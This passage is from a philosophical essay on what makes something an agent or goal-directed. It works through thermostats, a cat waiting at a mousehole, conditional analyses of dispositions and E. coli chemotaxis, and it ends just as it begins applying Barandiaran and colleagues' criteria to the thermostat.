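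Bennett's condition would also exclude an animal that waved its tentacles whenever it detected a certain chemical, so it does not exclude thermostats because they are machines. McCarthy argues on the other side that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways. But "it closes the switch when the room is cold" fits them all equally well, and Bennett is concerned with unity in the behaviour of a single creature or device.

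Interference can help show whether a system meets Bennett's condition. If the usual fuel dealer closed down, Dennett's improved thermostat would buy fuel from another one. An ordinary thermostat whose heater breaks can only keep the switch closed.

### Requiring adaptation to consequences

Kenton and colleagues avoid the objection by using a test that the thermostat fails. Their example is swapping the heater and the cooler. An existing thermostat would not adapt to the swap, so on their account it is not an agent.

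An engineer could revive the objection, though, by adding one rule to the thermostat: if the temperature has fallen for half an hour while the switch was closed, the device reverses its settings, so that the switch closes when the room is warm and opens when it is cold. In the room with the cooler, this device would soon turn the cooler off and let the room settle at 5°C, which is the best anyone could do with that equipment. The device has changed how it acts because its actions now lead to different results, so it seems to pass the strongest version of the test. Yet few people who deny that thermostats are agents would change their minds because of one extra rule.

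More interference would expose the device's limits. Suppose the heater is back, but someone has opened the window so wide that the room loses 250 watts per degree. The heater can now keep the room at only 17°C, so the temperature falls from 20°C even while the heater is running. If the fall lasts half an hour, the device reverses its settings and leaves the heater off, and the room cools to 5°C.

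Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence of agency. The experimenter needs to change the consequences in many ways, including some the designer did not foresee. This makes the triviality objection much harder to defend, because a machine that coped with a wide range of unforeseen changes would be very different from an ordinary thermostat.

### Counting the thermostat together with its designers

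Kenton and colleagues add that the verdict changes if one includes the process that created the thermostat. If the designers had known that the switch would control a cooler, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat and its creation process would then have adapted as a whole, so together they count as an agent. The claim about designers is plausible, since thermostats for air conditioners do close the switch when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they say something similar about trained programs whose policies no longer change.

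This reasoning does not make every artefact an agent by itself. A doorway alone is not an agent, because it stays the same height however many people hit their heads on it. The doorway and its carpenter together are an agent, because a carpenter who knew that the family was unusually tall would have made the doorway higher. So are a spoon and its manufacturer, because a manufacturer who knew that the spoon was for a baby would have made it smaller. Both of these systems pass the test because they include people, who adapt to consequences.

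With the designers included, the test still separates a thermostat, a doorway and a spoon from the stone, which happened to fit a pipe but which nobody made or chose for that purpose, so the test is not trivial. But the verdict is less informative, because it is the same for all three. It doesn't explain why anyone would find the thermostat more like an agent than the spoon. The obvious explanation is that the thermostat compensates for interference.

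It is also unclear what counts as a creation process. If flies had moved differently, natural selection would probably have given frogs a different strike. A frog's fixed reflex together with its evolutionary history might then count as an agent, although nobody designed the reflex.

The two systems also call for different experiments. Swapping the heater for a cooler today tests only the thermostat, because its designers finished their work without knowing about the swap. To test the thermostat together with its designers, an experimenter would have to tell them about the cooler before they started, or look at what designers have done in similar cases.

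*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it also lists a thermostat, describing it as reactive, with a model "implicit in design". A model that exists only in the design reflects what the designers knew. It helps explain why the thermostat works with a heater, but the thermostat can't use it to adapt if the heater is replaced with a cooler.

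### Whether the verdict depends on a frame of reference

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may be making different choices about what counts as the system and what counts as adapting. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can avoid such choices. They write from the perspective of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, and use the thermostat as their main example.

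"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the condition leaves open. It calls the four choices together a reference frame. Since an agent must meet all four conditions, the paper concludes that whether something is an agent depends on the frame.

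An observer could draw the boundary around the sensor and switch, or include the heater, or even the person who sets the dial. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes, a point that Abel and colleagues take from Kenton and colleagues. The closing of the switch seems to originate in the thermostat if the analysis leaves out the dial, but in a person if it includes the hand on the dial.

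Goals raise a harder problem, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour often represent the goal as a score for each outcome. If every outcome scores zero, everything the system could do is equally good, so this goal fits every system. Ruling it out requires a further principle, such as preferring goals that help predict what the system will do.

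A thermostat is adaptive if any change in output in response to input counts as adapting. If only a change in policy counts, it is not adaptive, because it always responds to the same input in the same way. The thermostat with the extra rule is harder to classify. It seems to change its policy when it reverses its settings, but we could also describe it as following one complicated, unchanging policy that sets the next switch position based on the last half hour of temperatures and switch positions.

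Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and offer neither a formal proof nor a principle for choosing a frame. But they make a good case that a verdict on the thermostat is incomplete until someone says what the system includes and which changes count. On this view, Kenton and colleagues' two verdicts, one for the thermostat alone and one for the thermostat with its designers, are compatible.

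The further claim that these choices are arbitrary is less convincing. Someone whose living room is freezing has a good reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat and its wiring and leave out the factory. And once an observer has chosen a frame, they can't choose the result of the experiment, which is that the room's temperature moves toward −25°C.

Interference also narrows down which goals a process could have. If someone turns the dial down to 17°C, a working thermostat lets the room cool to 17°C, whereas the broken one keeps it at 20°C. So the working thermostat's fixed goal can't be to keep the room at 20°C. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves goals underdetermined "without intervention". However, no experiment can exclude the empty goal.

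In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow. Whether a seated passenger is moving depends on whether one measures against the train or the ground, but both answers are objective. A better objection is that Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting agency in one frame into agency in another, whereas physicists have such a rule for speed.

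### Recent criteria that exclude the thermostat

Kagan and colleagues propose a criterion of their own, based on how a system transforms information. They divide systems into three classes. In Class I, the output R is the input I multiplied by a factor α, plus random noise ε:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

The factor may drift over time, but it does not depend on the input. In Class II, the system applies a fixed operation T, which may destroy information:

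R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).

In Class III, the operation itself changes after each output, according to a rule G:

T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)).

Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of those are.

A thermostat belongs in Class II by the paper's own definitions. In a Class I system, you can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. But knowing that a thermostat's switch is closed doesn't tell you whether the room is at 18°C or 8°C. The paper also describes Class I systems as having no memory, yet an ordinary thermostat has a little. At exactly 20°C, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The paper lists "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. In the paper's simulation,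 the switch alternates on a fixed schedule regardless of the input, so it models the timer rather than the thermostat.

These mistakes don't affect the exclusion, because an ordinary thermostat has a fixed rule and so is not in Class III either. To explain why agents must be in Class III, Kagan and colleagues appeal partly to what most people would say about thermostats, which only repeats the claim that a thermostat is not an agent. They also give a real argument, that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternative possibilities. But this supports a requirement of deliberation, and a system can be in Class III without deliberating. Their own example of a Class III system is an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity to suit its recent activity.

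Class III also differs from adaptation to consequences. Kagan and colleagues say that the operation changes in response to the consequences of the system's earlier behaviour, but their formula includes only the system's output, not its effect on the world. A thermostat whose contacts became slightly less sensitive each time they closed would satisfy the formula, but with the cooler connected, it could still drive the room towards −25°C.

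Other authors exclude the thermostat by their choice of subject. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires an agent to deliberate using a model. It acknowledges that some accounts in artificial intelligence extend agency to thermostats, but sets them aside because its subject is the agency behind human decisions, which quantum theories of mind and free will try to explain. In support, it notes that several disciplines treat model-based deliberation as a hallmark of genuine agency. This is a good reason to study deliberating agents, but it doesn't rule out simpler ones.

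*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent that it calls "deliberately restrictive". An agent must have a "policy generator", so a system that only follows a fixed policy is not an agent. One of the paper's examples of such a system is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps software running on a group of computers in a state that someone has specified. An ordinary thermostat is excluded for the same reason. The exclusion is stipulated, but it is practical because the paper deals with problems that hardly arise for a thermostat, such as who may change an agent's goals and what the agent has authority to do.

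Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent needs at least five things: standing intentions, perception of the situation, a judgement of how significant the situation is, selection of behaviour within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. The thermostat fails because its threshold is fixed and it does not judge how significant a situation is. But Dias Ferreira treats its set point as a minimal mandate, a record of what someone has authorised it to do on their behalf. That makes the thermostat a "delegated system" and not a delegated agent. A chatbot without lasting memory is also a delegated system.

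The definition itself excludes the thermostat, but Dias Ferreira also argues that judging significance matters. The example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and a health alert within a short time. An assistant that noticed all three but could not tell which mattered most would be doing its job badly. This is a good argument about assistants, but it leaves open whether something that cannot judge significance could be a simpler kind of agent.

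The requirement is also hard to apply to more advanced thermostats. According to Dias Ferreira, judging significance means drawing on something the system keeps beyond its current input, and weighing how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. Many modern controllers set the heating according to how far the room is from the set point, how long it has been off target and how fast the temperature is changing. They keep a running total of past errors and respond more strongly to larger ones, which partly meets both conditions. But the formula that combines these quantities is fixed, and if a cooler replaced the heater, the controller would still drive the room towards −25°C.

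## A cat waiting at an empty mousehole

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole for an hour, and no mouse comes out. Most people who saw it would say the cat was after a mouse, though a complete record of the hour would show it only sitting still. It hasn't caught a mouse, and since nothing disturbed it, it hasn't compensated for any interference either.

As Tugby recounts, the philosopher Israel Scheffler used this cat in 1963 to argue against the mid-century attempt to define goals by outward behaviour. The ball in the bowl is a problem for that attempt because it behaves as if it had a goal but probably has none. The cat poses the opposite problem, since it probably has a goal that the behavioural definition misses.

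### Goals that are never reached

On the simplest mid-century accounts, plasticity and persistence show that a system has a goal only if the system reaches it. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called these "trial and success" theories and complained that much behaviour aims at goals that are never reached. Tugby calls this the problem of failure, which is how to distinguish a system that never reaches its goal from one that has no goal.

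A theory of goals can't treat failure as a minor exception. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that explaining behaviour by a goal presupposes that the system might not achieve it. A planet can't make a mistake in its orbit the way a cat can by waiting at the wrong hole.

One could appeal to other cats that have crouched at mouseholes and caught mice, since this cat's behaviour belongs to a type that often ends with a mouse. That works for cats, but not for goals that nobody has ever reached. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), mentions scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. They can't have plasticity with respect to finding it, because no route leads there. Negative feedback doesn't help either if it requires a signal from the target, as when a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship, because an element that doesn't exist can't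 send one.

### Mouse, bird or cream

If theorists drop the requirement that a system reach its goal, they need another way to identify the goal, because a cat crouching in front of a hole could be waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who has probably cried on some nights while both parents slept through it. He could have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. If having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, and the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then nothing makes one of them the real goal. The difficulty is therefore more than his parents not knowing which goal he had.

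Theorists who hoped to explain goals without mentioning minds can't give the natural answer, that the baby wanted milk or that the cat intends to catch a mouse, because an intention is already directed at a goal.

### What the cat would do if a mouse appeared

The obvious repair is to look at what the cat would do in other circumstances. Nagel sometimes wrote this way about the body's control of water, saying that the kidneys would have responded differently if the blood had taken in more water. For the cat, Tugby formulates the idea roughly as follows:

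> The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse by persistent means if one appeared from the hole.

"By persistent means" requires the cat to adjust to what the mouse does, for example by chasing it if it runs. "If and only if" makes the statement a definition, so the conditional has to be true whenever the cat has the goal and false whenever it doesn't. One clear exception in either direction refutes the definition.

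An experimenter who releases a mouse tests whether this conditional is true. If the definition is correct, the experiment settles whether the cat was after a mouse. Otherwise, the result is only evidence and could be misleading.

Philosophers have had a very similar argument about dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example. A vase can be fragile for a century without breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that an object never needs to actually do anything to have its dispositions. The simplest analysis, which *Teleological Dispositions* describes and criticises, is that a vase is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby's main observation is that the well-known counterexamples to this analysis closely match older and less familiar objections to conditional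 definitions of goals.

### Interference that removes the goal

Suppose the cat's owner is standing by with salmon, which the cat much prefers to mice, and would offer it as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then turn to the salmon and let the mouse go. So the conditional is false, and by the definition the cat isn't after a mouse. But no mouse has appeared, and the owner hasn't offered anything yet. The cat is still waiting for a mouse, even though it would lose interest if one came.

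C. B. Martin published the corresponding example about dispositions in 1994. One might define a wire as live if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a machine, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but current would never flow into the conductor. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition just as it is about to take effect.

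Nissen had described similar cases in 1981. In one, a person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, someone means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle straight away. Neither would persist, yet both have the goal beforehand. If the first person has crossed the city to fetch the key, it is hard to maintain that she never really wanted to open the door, even though she would give up so easily.

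An interference can also create a goal. *Teleological Dispositions* notes that a thing may acquire a disposition under the same condition that triggers it. For example, a cat asleep beside the hole might wake at the first squeak and catch the mouse. This cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, but it isn't waiting for anything while it sleeps. An experimenter who released a mouse would get the same result from this cat as from one crouching at the hole.

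### Lewis's repair

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis tried to save the conditional analysis of dispositions from finks. His key idea is that a fink works by changing the object itself. A glass that would turn to rubber as soon as a hammer touched it wouldn't break if someone hit it, but it would break if it kept its present structure when hit. That structure is an intrinsic property, meaning it belongs to the glass itself and doesn't depend on its surroundings.

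*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* simplifies the resulting definition. A thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property B in virtue of which it would respond that way if it received the stimulus and kept B. In Lewis's full version, the thing must keep B long enough to respond.

Tugby adapts this to the cat by saying that if a mouse appeared at time *t*, and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties until a later time *t′*, the cat would catch it by persistent means. The salmon is no longer a problem, because a cat that turns to the salmon has lost one of those properties. The same goes for the person who would give up at the sight of the lock.

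Tugby mentions that someone would have to specify which properties the cat keeps, but sets this aside because he thinks other counterexamples defeat the definition anyway. The question is more serious than he suggests. If the property is wanting a mouse, the definition relies on the kind of notion it was meant to explain. If it is some state of the cat's brain, the theorist has to explain why that state matters and not another, without saying that it is the one that makes the cat want a mouse.

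Lewis's own formula avoids this difficulty by requiring only that some suitable property exist, without naming it. But the sleeping cat then qualifies, because it still has the nerves and muscles that would wake it and let it catch a mouse. This is fine as an account of dispositions, since a sleeping cat is disposed to catch mice even though it isn't after one at the moment. The comparison with fragility fails here, because a vase can be fragile without there being any further question about what it is trying to do.

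### Interference that blocks the goal

Suppose the owner has tied the cat to a table leg with a short lead. If a mouse appeared, the cat would lunge and the lead would stop it. The cat would keep all its intrinsic properties, including its interest in the mouse, but wouldn't catch it. So Lewis's version wrongly implies that the cat isn't after a mouse.

Alexander Bird raised this kind of objection against Lewis in 1998. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent one by absorbing radiation. The rods do this without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties, so the objection holds even if those properties stay fixed. Philosophers call something that interferes in this way an antidote or a mask.

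The definition would become circular if it required only that the cat would try to catch the mouse, because trying means trying to reach a goal. Requiring movements that normally lead to a catch avoids the word "try", but the theorist must then explain what counts as normal.

### Outcomes that mimic a goal

Something can also reliably produce a result that isn't its goal. In Lewis's example about fragility, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when someone strikes it, and a person nearby who hates the noise would come and tear the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if someone struck it, although it isn't fragile.

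In 1984, Douglas Ehring described a comparable animal, a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses its target and generally only wounds it. If an experimenter released one animal after another, the bird would persistently chase each one and usually wound it. By the conditional definition, the bird's goal is therefore to wound rather than to kill.

Tugby notes that one can also read this as blocking. Perhaps the prey in this region cast unusual shadows that confuse the bird, and it would kill them anywhere else. The better reading depends on the details of the story, but the definition gives the wrong goal on both.

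An experimenter could still make progress with Ehring's bird by offering it an animal that is already wounded. A bird that only wanted to wound would have no reason to attack it, but one that wanted to kill would. No doubt someone could invent a bird that misled the experimenter here too. That would be another counterexample to the definition, but it wouldn't make the experiment useless with real birds.

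Tugby also treats Scheffler's bowl of cream as a case of mimicry. If someone put down cream, the crouching cat would go for it, just as if cream had been its goal. This seems closer to the sleeping cat case than to the styrofoam dish case, because the cream would give the cat a new goal. Either way, the conditional about cream is as true as the one about a mouse. So the repair doesn't solve the problem of multiple goals, which was one of the main reasons for introducing it.

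A better experiment would test what keeps the cat at the hole. If the cat left when someone sealed the hole but stayed when someone took away the cream in the kitchen, that would be good evidence that it was waiting for a mouse, even though it likes cream. Experimenters can also make one food less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it, as they have done with rats. But a definition built on these results would face the same kinds of counterexample. For example, the noise of sealing the hole might frighten away a cat that was only there for the warmth.

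### "Unless something interferes"

Something goes wrong in all these cases, so it's natural to add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered. Andrew Woodfield considered a similar condition in 1976 on behalf of the mid-century theorists, though he was not one of them. His version was that the behaviour would have achieved the goal if there had been no obstacles.

The proviso needs an account of what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could write a complete list, because there is no limit to the things that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents the result, the proviso makes the definition empty, because it then requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. The same is true of the doormat, since its lack of legs would count as one of the obstacles, so everything would have every goal.

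More modest provisos tend to be circular. Tugby shows this with another of Scheffler's animals, a dog that is stuck in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog seems to want to get out, but if someone opened the door, it might feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay. One could say that the dog would leave provided that its goal didn't change, but this defines goals in terms of goals. One could say instead that it would leave in ideal conditions, but for a dog that wants to leave, those are conditions in which nothing changes or frustrates that goal, so one has to know the goal to identify them.

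Another option is to allow some exceptions. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the relevant condition holds. Tugby considers this one of the more promising recent proposals, but adds that it faces its own triviality worry. In the cat's case, the proposal would let us ignore the salmon and the lead, since most mice appear without either. It would not help with Ehring's bird, which usually wounds its prey, or with a clumsy kitten that would nearly always let the mouse escape.

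Busck Gundersen (2017) examines several strategies for defending conditional analyses of dispositions against masking and mimicry, and concludes that none saves Lewis's version. Some fail, and the others threaten to make his amendments redundant. Tugby argues more cautiously that the difficulties with conditional definitions of goals are serious enough to justify looking for an alternative. He doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition could work.

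The strongest version of the test has the same weakness when used as a definition, because it also concerns what a system would do. Suppose the dog in the cave can adapt to consequences, so it would learn to push the door if pawing stopped working. But if changing the door also let in cold air, the dog might lose its wish to leave before it could learn anything. It would then fail the test despite having the ability the test was meant to detect.

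Interference can still be a useful way to find out about goals. People can learn that a kind of glass is fragile by dropping a few, even though philosophers can describe a glass that would turn to rubber when dropped. Most cats have no owner waiting to give them salmon, and an experimenter who suspects there is one can ask the owner to leave. The experimenter needs some prior idea of what the cat wants in order to decide which complications to remove. That would make a definition circular, but scientists rely on prior ideas in most experiments.

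### Goals as real properties

If conditionals don't define goals, we still need to explain why they are true. Tugby argues that the conditionals are true because the cat has its goal, rather than the reverse. On his view, having a goal is a real property of the cat that explains why it would pounce in most circumstances but not in others.

Tugby bases this on a theory of dispositions as powers, which are real properties that can't be reduced to facts about what would happen. A power is directed at an outcome whether or not that outcome occurs. He draws on Nick Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions*, which holds that being disposed to break when struck just is being in a state directed at that end. Tugby suggests that a goal is what a power is directed at when the power belongs to a complex system and is plastic and persistent. The cat at the empty hole is then an ordinary case of a power whose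 outcome hasn't occurred, like the solubility of a sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water.

Manley and Wasserman object that we understand Kroll's basic notion of directedness no better than we understand dispositions. David Armstrong, a critic of powers, thought it strange that an object should point to something that doesn't exist. Tugby replies that a power is directed at a type of event, such as catching a mouse, rather than at a particular catch. He holds that types exist even if nothing of the type ever happens. We don't need this controversial claim for the cat, since other cats have caught mice, but we do need it for the search for a non-existent element.

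Impossible goals are harder to explain. Ehring described a man, Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. It seems odd to say that Smith has a power to do this. Tugby thinks his theory can allow for it, but he is less sure about logically impossible goals, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture, and accepts that these might require a separate account.

The cat itself also poses a difficulty, because it has both the power to catch mice and the power to drink cream, and both are plastic and persistent. Tugby could say that only the first is active, since he distinguishes a missile seeking a target from one in storage. But nothing has come out of the hole to trigger the cat's power to catch mice. Something else must have made it active, presumably something in the cat's brain, and describing that would largely explain why the cat is after a mouse.

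### Goals as internal representations

The other main alternative starts with what is inside the system. Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal and gets its feedback from that representation, not from the target itself. The position of a thermostat's dial might represent 20°C even if the heater is broken and the room never gets that warm. Likewise, a cat with a representation of catching a mouse could have that goal in a house without mice.

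This handles failure well but is hard to apply to every case the mid-century theorists wanted to include. A person can read a thermostat's dial, but it is doubtful that the dial represents anything to the thermostat. Nagel's tadpole is an even harder case. Woodfield tried to include such cases by counting a process as goal-directed if it comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Okasha recounts Nagel's reply that whatever guides the tadpole's development, perhaps a complex set of genes, is not usefully like a desire or a belief, and agrees with it.

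Explaining a cat's goals by what its mind represents may also be circular. A state that represents something is about that thing, and Tugby doubts that anyone can explain how a state can be about something without bringing in goals or purposes. This circularity is a problem only for people who want to explain goals in other terms, so someone content to explain a cat's goals by its mind can accept it.

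Representation is much more plausible in a cat than in a thermostat or a tadpole, but it doesn't remove the problem of multiple goals. Many cats will pounce on a toy mouse on a string, so the state that guides the cat at the hole might represent mice or anything small that darts about. If we can decide only by asking what the cat would chase, we are relying on conditionals again, and they face the same counterexamples. But an experimenter can also watch what the cat does after it catches the toy. If it bites the toy, drops it and goes back to the hole, it was probably not waiting for just anything that moved.

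## A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims towards sugars and amino acids. It has no nervous system and can't steer. It reaches food by changing how often it turns in a random direction. Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals, and biologists understand this example of it in unusual detail.

### Runs, tumbles and a four-second memory

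The cell swims by rotating a few thin filaments called flagella. When the motors that drive the flagella turn counterclockwise, the cell swims in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles and then sets off in another direction (Hazelbauer, 2012, *Bacterial Chemotaxis*). Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces a track that Berg and Brown published in 1972, in which one cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. Its average speed was 21 micrometres per second, or about ten body lengths per second.

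If the surroundings are the same everywhere, the cell wanders. In a gradient of an attractive chemical, it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. This makes runs towards the source longer on average than runs away from it, so the cell drifts towards the source.

The cell needs a way to detect that the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland calculated in 1972 that comparing the concentrations at the two ends of its body would hardly work. In a gradient that bacteria readily climb, the two concentrations differ by about one part in 10,000. A small volume of water near either end might contain only 60 molecules of the chemical, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 8.

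They tested the alternative, that the cell compares the present with the recent past. Using *Salmonella*, another bacterium, they suddenly mixed the cells into a uniform solution of a different concentration. The cells tumbled more after a sudden fall in concentration and swam unusually smoothly after a sudden rise, then gradually went back to normal. Cells that compared their two ends would have found no difference and swum as usual.

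Hazelbauer explains how the comparison works in *E. coli*:

1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. This inhibits an enzyme that would otherwise attach phosphate to a small protein. With phosphate attached, the protein makes the motors turn clockwise, so less of it means fewer tumbles.
3. More slowly, another enzyme adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors. The tags cancel the effect of the attractant, and tumbling returns to its usual rate.
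4. If the concentration falls, the cell tumbles more until a further enzyme has removed enough of the tags.

The binding reflects the current concentration. The tags lag about four seconds behind the binding, so they act as a short memory of what the concentration was.

Biologists call the resetting in steps 3 and 4 adaptation. It adjusts the cell's sensitivity to match the amount of chemical around it, and it works the same way whether or not the chemical benefits the cell, so it is different from adaptation to consequences.

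The bacterium passes the compensation test. If someone turned it around mid-run, the concentration around it would fall and it would soon tumble. Collisions with water molecules constantly push it off course in a similar way. If the source moved, the cell would drift towards the new position, and if someone raised the concentration everywhere, the tags would reset its sensitivity so that it could keep climbing. The compensation is loose. The cell often swims the wrong way for a while, which is why the bacteria Lee and McShea measured scored so low on persistence.

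A bacterium can also fail to detect a gradient of one attractant when there is a high, even concentration of another that acts on the same receptor. Adler's laboratory used this "jamming" to help work out which receptors the cell has.

### Chemicals the cell cannot eat

In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical. If so, a cell should stop swimming towards a chemical once it can no longer get energy from it. Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested this idea in a 1969 paper that Lecuit reproduces in part.

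Adler filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical and pushed it into a suspension of *E. coli*. The chemical diffused out and formed a gradient. An hour later he washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate, and counted the colonies the next day.

Some good foods did not attract the bacteria. Glucose at its most effective concentration drew in about 187,000 bacteria, but glycerol drew in no more than a tube without attractant, although the bacteria could live on it as their only source of carbon and energy. The amino acid serine attracted them strongly, but pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily use, did not. Adler showed that the bacteria still responded to attractants when pyruvate or succinate was present, so these chemicals weren't simply disabling them.

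Adler then tested bacteria that couldn't use an attractant. One strain had mutations in three genes for enzymes that break down the sugar galactose, and another lacked all three genes. Both swam strongly towards galactose, which he had purified so that traces of glucose couldn't explain the result. Normal bacteria also swam towards chemicals that resembled their usual attractants but were largely useless to them. Hazelbauer describes the response as "independent of benefit".

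Other mutants showed the reverse. In 1967 Armstrong, Adler and Dahl had described a strain that swam vigorously and consumed serine but never headed towards it. So in *E. coli*, the ability to consume a chemical and the ability to swim towards it can each exist without the other.

The galactose mutants seem to fail the strongest version of the test. Galactose feeds a normal cell but not a mutant, yet the mutant still swims towards it. This resembles the thermostat that keeps its switch closed after someone has replaced the heater with a cooler.

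However, the cooler changed what the thermostat measures, whereas swimming up the gradient still brings the mutant to more galactose. If its goal is to reach galactose, it is succeeding and has nothing to adapt to, but if its goal is nourishment, it is failing and keeps swimming up the gradient anyway. Adler's results can't settle which description is right, although a cell that ignores glycerol is clearly not following nourishment as such.

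Adler was also not looking for learning, and an hour is a short time. A better experiment would repeatedly offer the mutants galactose and a usable attractant, to see whether they came to prefer the usable one. The known mechanism gives little reason to expect that preference, because the tags on the receptors depend on binding, not on feeding. Growth conditions do affect which chemicals *E. coli* pursues, and can make some of its responses much stronger. But such a change would count as adaptation to consequences only if it depended on where the bacterium's own swimming had led.

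The choice of experiment also affects the result. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* describes a second method, in which bacteria grow in soft agar and create gradients themselves by eating the chemicals around them. A mutant that can't use galactose would create no gradient of it, so it would probably show no attraction to galactose in this set-up. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the mutant had adapted, when there was no galactose gradient for it to follow.

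Some bacteria pursue a chemical only if they can use it. Poole, Smith and Armitage report in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants* that *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* swims towards the amino acid alanine but not towards a similar chemical that enters the cell by the same route and can't be used as food. If alanine stopped feeding the cell, the cell would presumably stop swimming towards it. But this could still be compensation, because the cell might follow a fixed rule of swimming wherever its metabolism speeds up. A chemical that fed the cell briefly and then poisoned it would test whether the cell was only following that rule.

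### A boundary, an active part and norms of its own

Whether the galactose mutant is failing depends on its goal. The main rival to tests based on interference tries to find that goal in how a cell keeps itself alive. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say an agent must define itself as an individual, be an active source of its exchanges with its surroundings, and regulate those exchanges by its own norms. They think even very simple cells can meet all three conditions.

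The first condition concerns the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this to a network in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

An experimenter can check for such a network by isolating its parts. A thermostat fails this check because its sensor and heater don't depend on each other, though this independence helped it meet Nagel's requirement. It is a single system only because people built it and treat it as one.

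Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't get its boundary from an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need its own observer, and so on forever. But this shows only that some agents must define their own boundaries. An agent that does so could then observe other agents and define their boundaries for them.

The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is harder to state. They first consider whether the agent supplies the energy for the movement. This fits a bacterium that drives its own flagella, but not a bird gliding on the wind, which supplies little of the energy yet seems to be acting. They then consider statistical measures of which side influences the other more. These are hard to apply to a person who dives off a cliff, because for most of the way down the dive is physically almost the same as an accidental fall.

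Their solution is to ask whether the system changes the terms of the exchange. In slightly simplified notation, they write:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the conditions under which they affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical, since how each side changes depends on both. The third line adds that, for some period, the system's own state alters some of the conditions. The diver's legs push off and remove the support of the ground. The bird tilts its wings, so the same wind carries it somewhere else. Neither has to be in control all the time.

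This deals with the gliding bird but makes the condition easy to meet. A thermostat meets it, because closing its switch changes how the heating affects the room. The other two conditions therefore have to exclude the thermostat.

Barandiaran and colleagues' third condition, normativity, excludes the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease from action. The person's body maintains itself and produces the movements, but the tremor serves no norm of the person's own. It also differs from the overshooting hand that Rosenblueth and his colleagues described, where the distance from the glass guides the movement even though the hand misses. A kitten warmed by its mother is the opposite case, because the kitten's body needs the warmth but the mother provides it.

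A cell's norms come from its fragile chemistry. Its network of reactions stops unless it takes in materials and energy, so some exchanges with its surroundings are better for it than others, whatever anyone thinks of them. By contrast, a thermostat can survive a freezing room, so its 20°C setting matters to the people who live there and not to the device itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves judge the bacterium and the tremor, and they discuss the bird as an example of action. Applying their conditions to the thermostat as well gives the following results.

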